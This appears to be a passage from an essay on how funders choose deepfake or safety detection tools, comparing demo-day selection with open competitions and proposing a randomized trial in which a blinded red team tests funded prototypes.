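The experiment shows that a voice can change a decision, but its participants were not professional investors risking their own money, so the 36-point gap is a poor estimate of the effect at a demo day. The direction of the effect still matters for safety tools, because a narrator's sex has nothing to do with how easily someone can fool a detector. In the earlier model of selection, anything irrelevant that affects the judges' scores brings the correlation between those scores and robustness closer to zero. Adding judges would average out their individual moods but not a prejudice they all share.

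### Open competitions in the US Air Force

Howell, Rathje and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), a study of research awards to small companies. The US Air Force had traditionally asked for particular technologies, but in 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

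Evaluators scored the applications, and the money went to those above a cut-off. The researchers then compared narrow winners with narrow losers.

An open award increased a company's chance of later receiving venture capital by about five percentage points, and its chance of winning a defence contract outside the small-business programme by about seven. Awards for specified technologies had no detectable effect on either, but they made companies more likely to win further awards of the same kind.

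Critics can cite the first half of this finding, that winning brought in money that nearly identical losers did not get. A funder who picks badly at an early stage may therefore misdirect later investors too. But the defence contracts suggest that the open competitions rewarded more than a good story, because military buyers went on to spend their own budgets on the winners.

The study provides less evidence about live demonstrations, because the variable was who defined the problem, and the companies competed largely on written material. A contract also shows that a buyer wanted a product, but not that the product could withstand an opponent. The practical lesson for a sponsor of safety tools is to leave the problem open-ended and test the resulting tools strictly.

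### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested whether tools that funders chose based on a demonstration resist attack better or worse than tools they chose in other ways. Comparing a demo-day investor's portfolio with a research foundation's would not settle the question, because different teams apply to each.

A group of funders could run a proper trial:

1. Every applicant submits a working prototype and agrees to later testing.
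2. A lottery assigns each applicant to one of two panels with equal budgets. One panel watches live demonstrations, and the other reads proposals and the applicant's own test results. Applicants learn the panel only after they submit the prototype, so they cannot build for it.
3. A red team that does not know which panel chose a tool attacks every funded prototype for the same number of hours, along with a random sample of the rejected ones.
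4. A year later, the red team attacks the current versions.

The first round of attacks would show which panel picked stronger tools, and the rejected sample would show whether either panel chose better than chance. The second round would show whether the tools stayed strong. A team that expects to win its next funding with a demonstration may spend the first grant preparing for it, and its tool could start out strong and then fall behind.

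The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of the tools from one panel survive the attack, compared with 50% from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, the funders would need about 90 funded tools per panel. If each attack cost $5,000, the first round on all 180 tools would cost $900,000. Recording how many hours each tool lasted, instead of only whether it survived, would give more information for the same money.

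If the Home Office kept the 17 entries from 2024, a much cheaper option would be to run them all through its new framework and see whether the six that went on stage do better than the 11 that did not. With so few entries, only a strong relationship would show up, and old detectors will do badly on new fakes whoever built them. But the results would be the first direct evidence of whether the organisers put the right teams in front of the people with the money.
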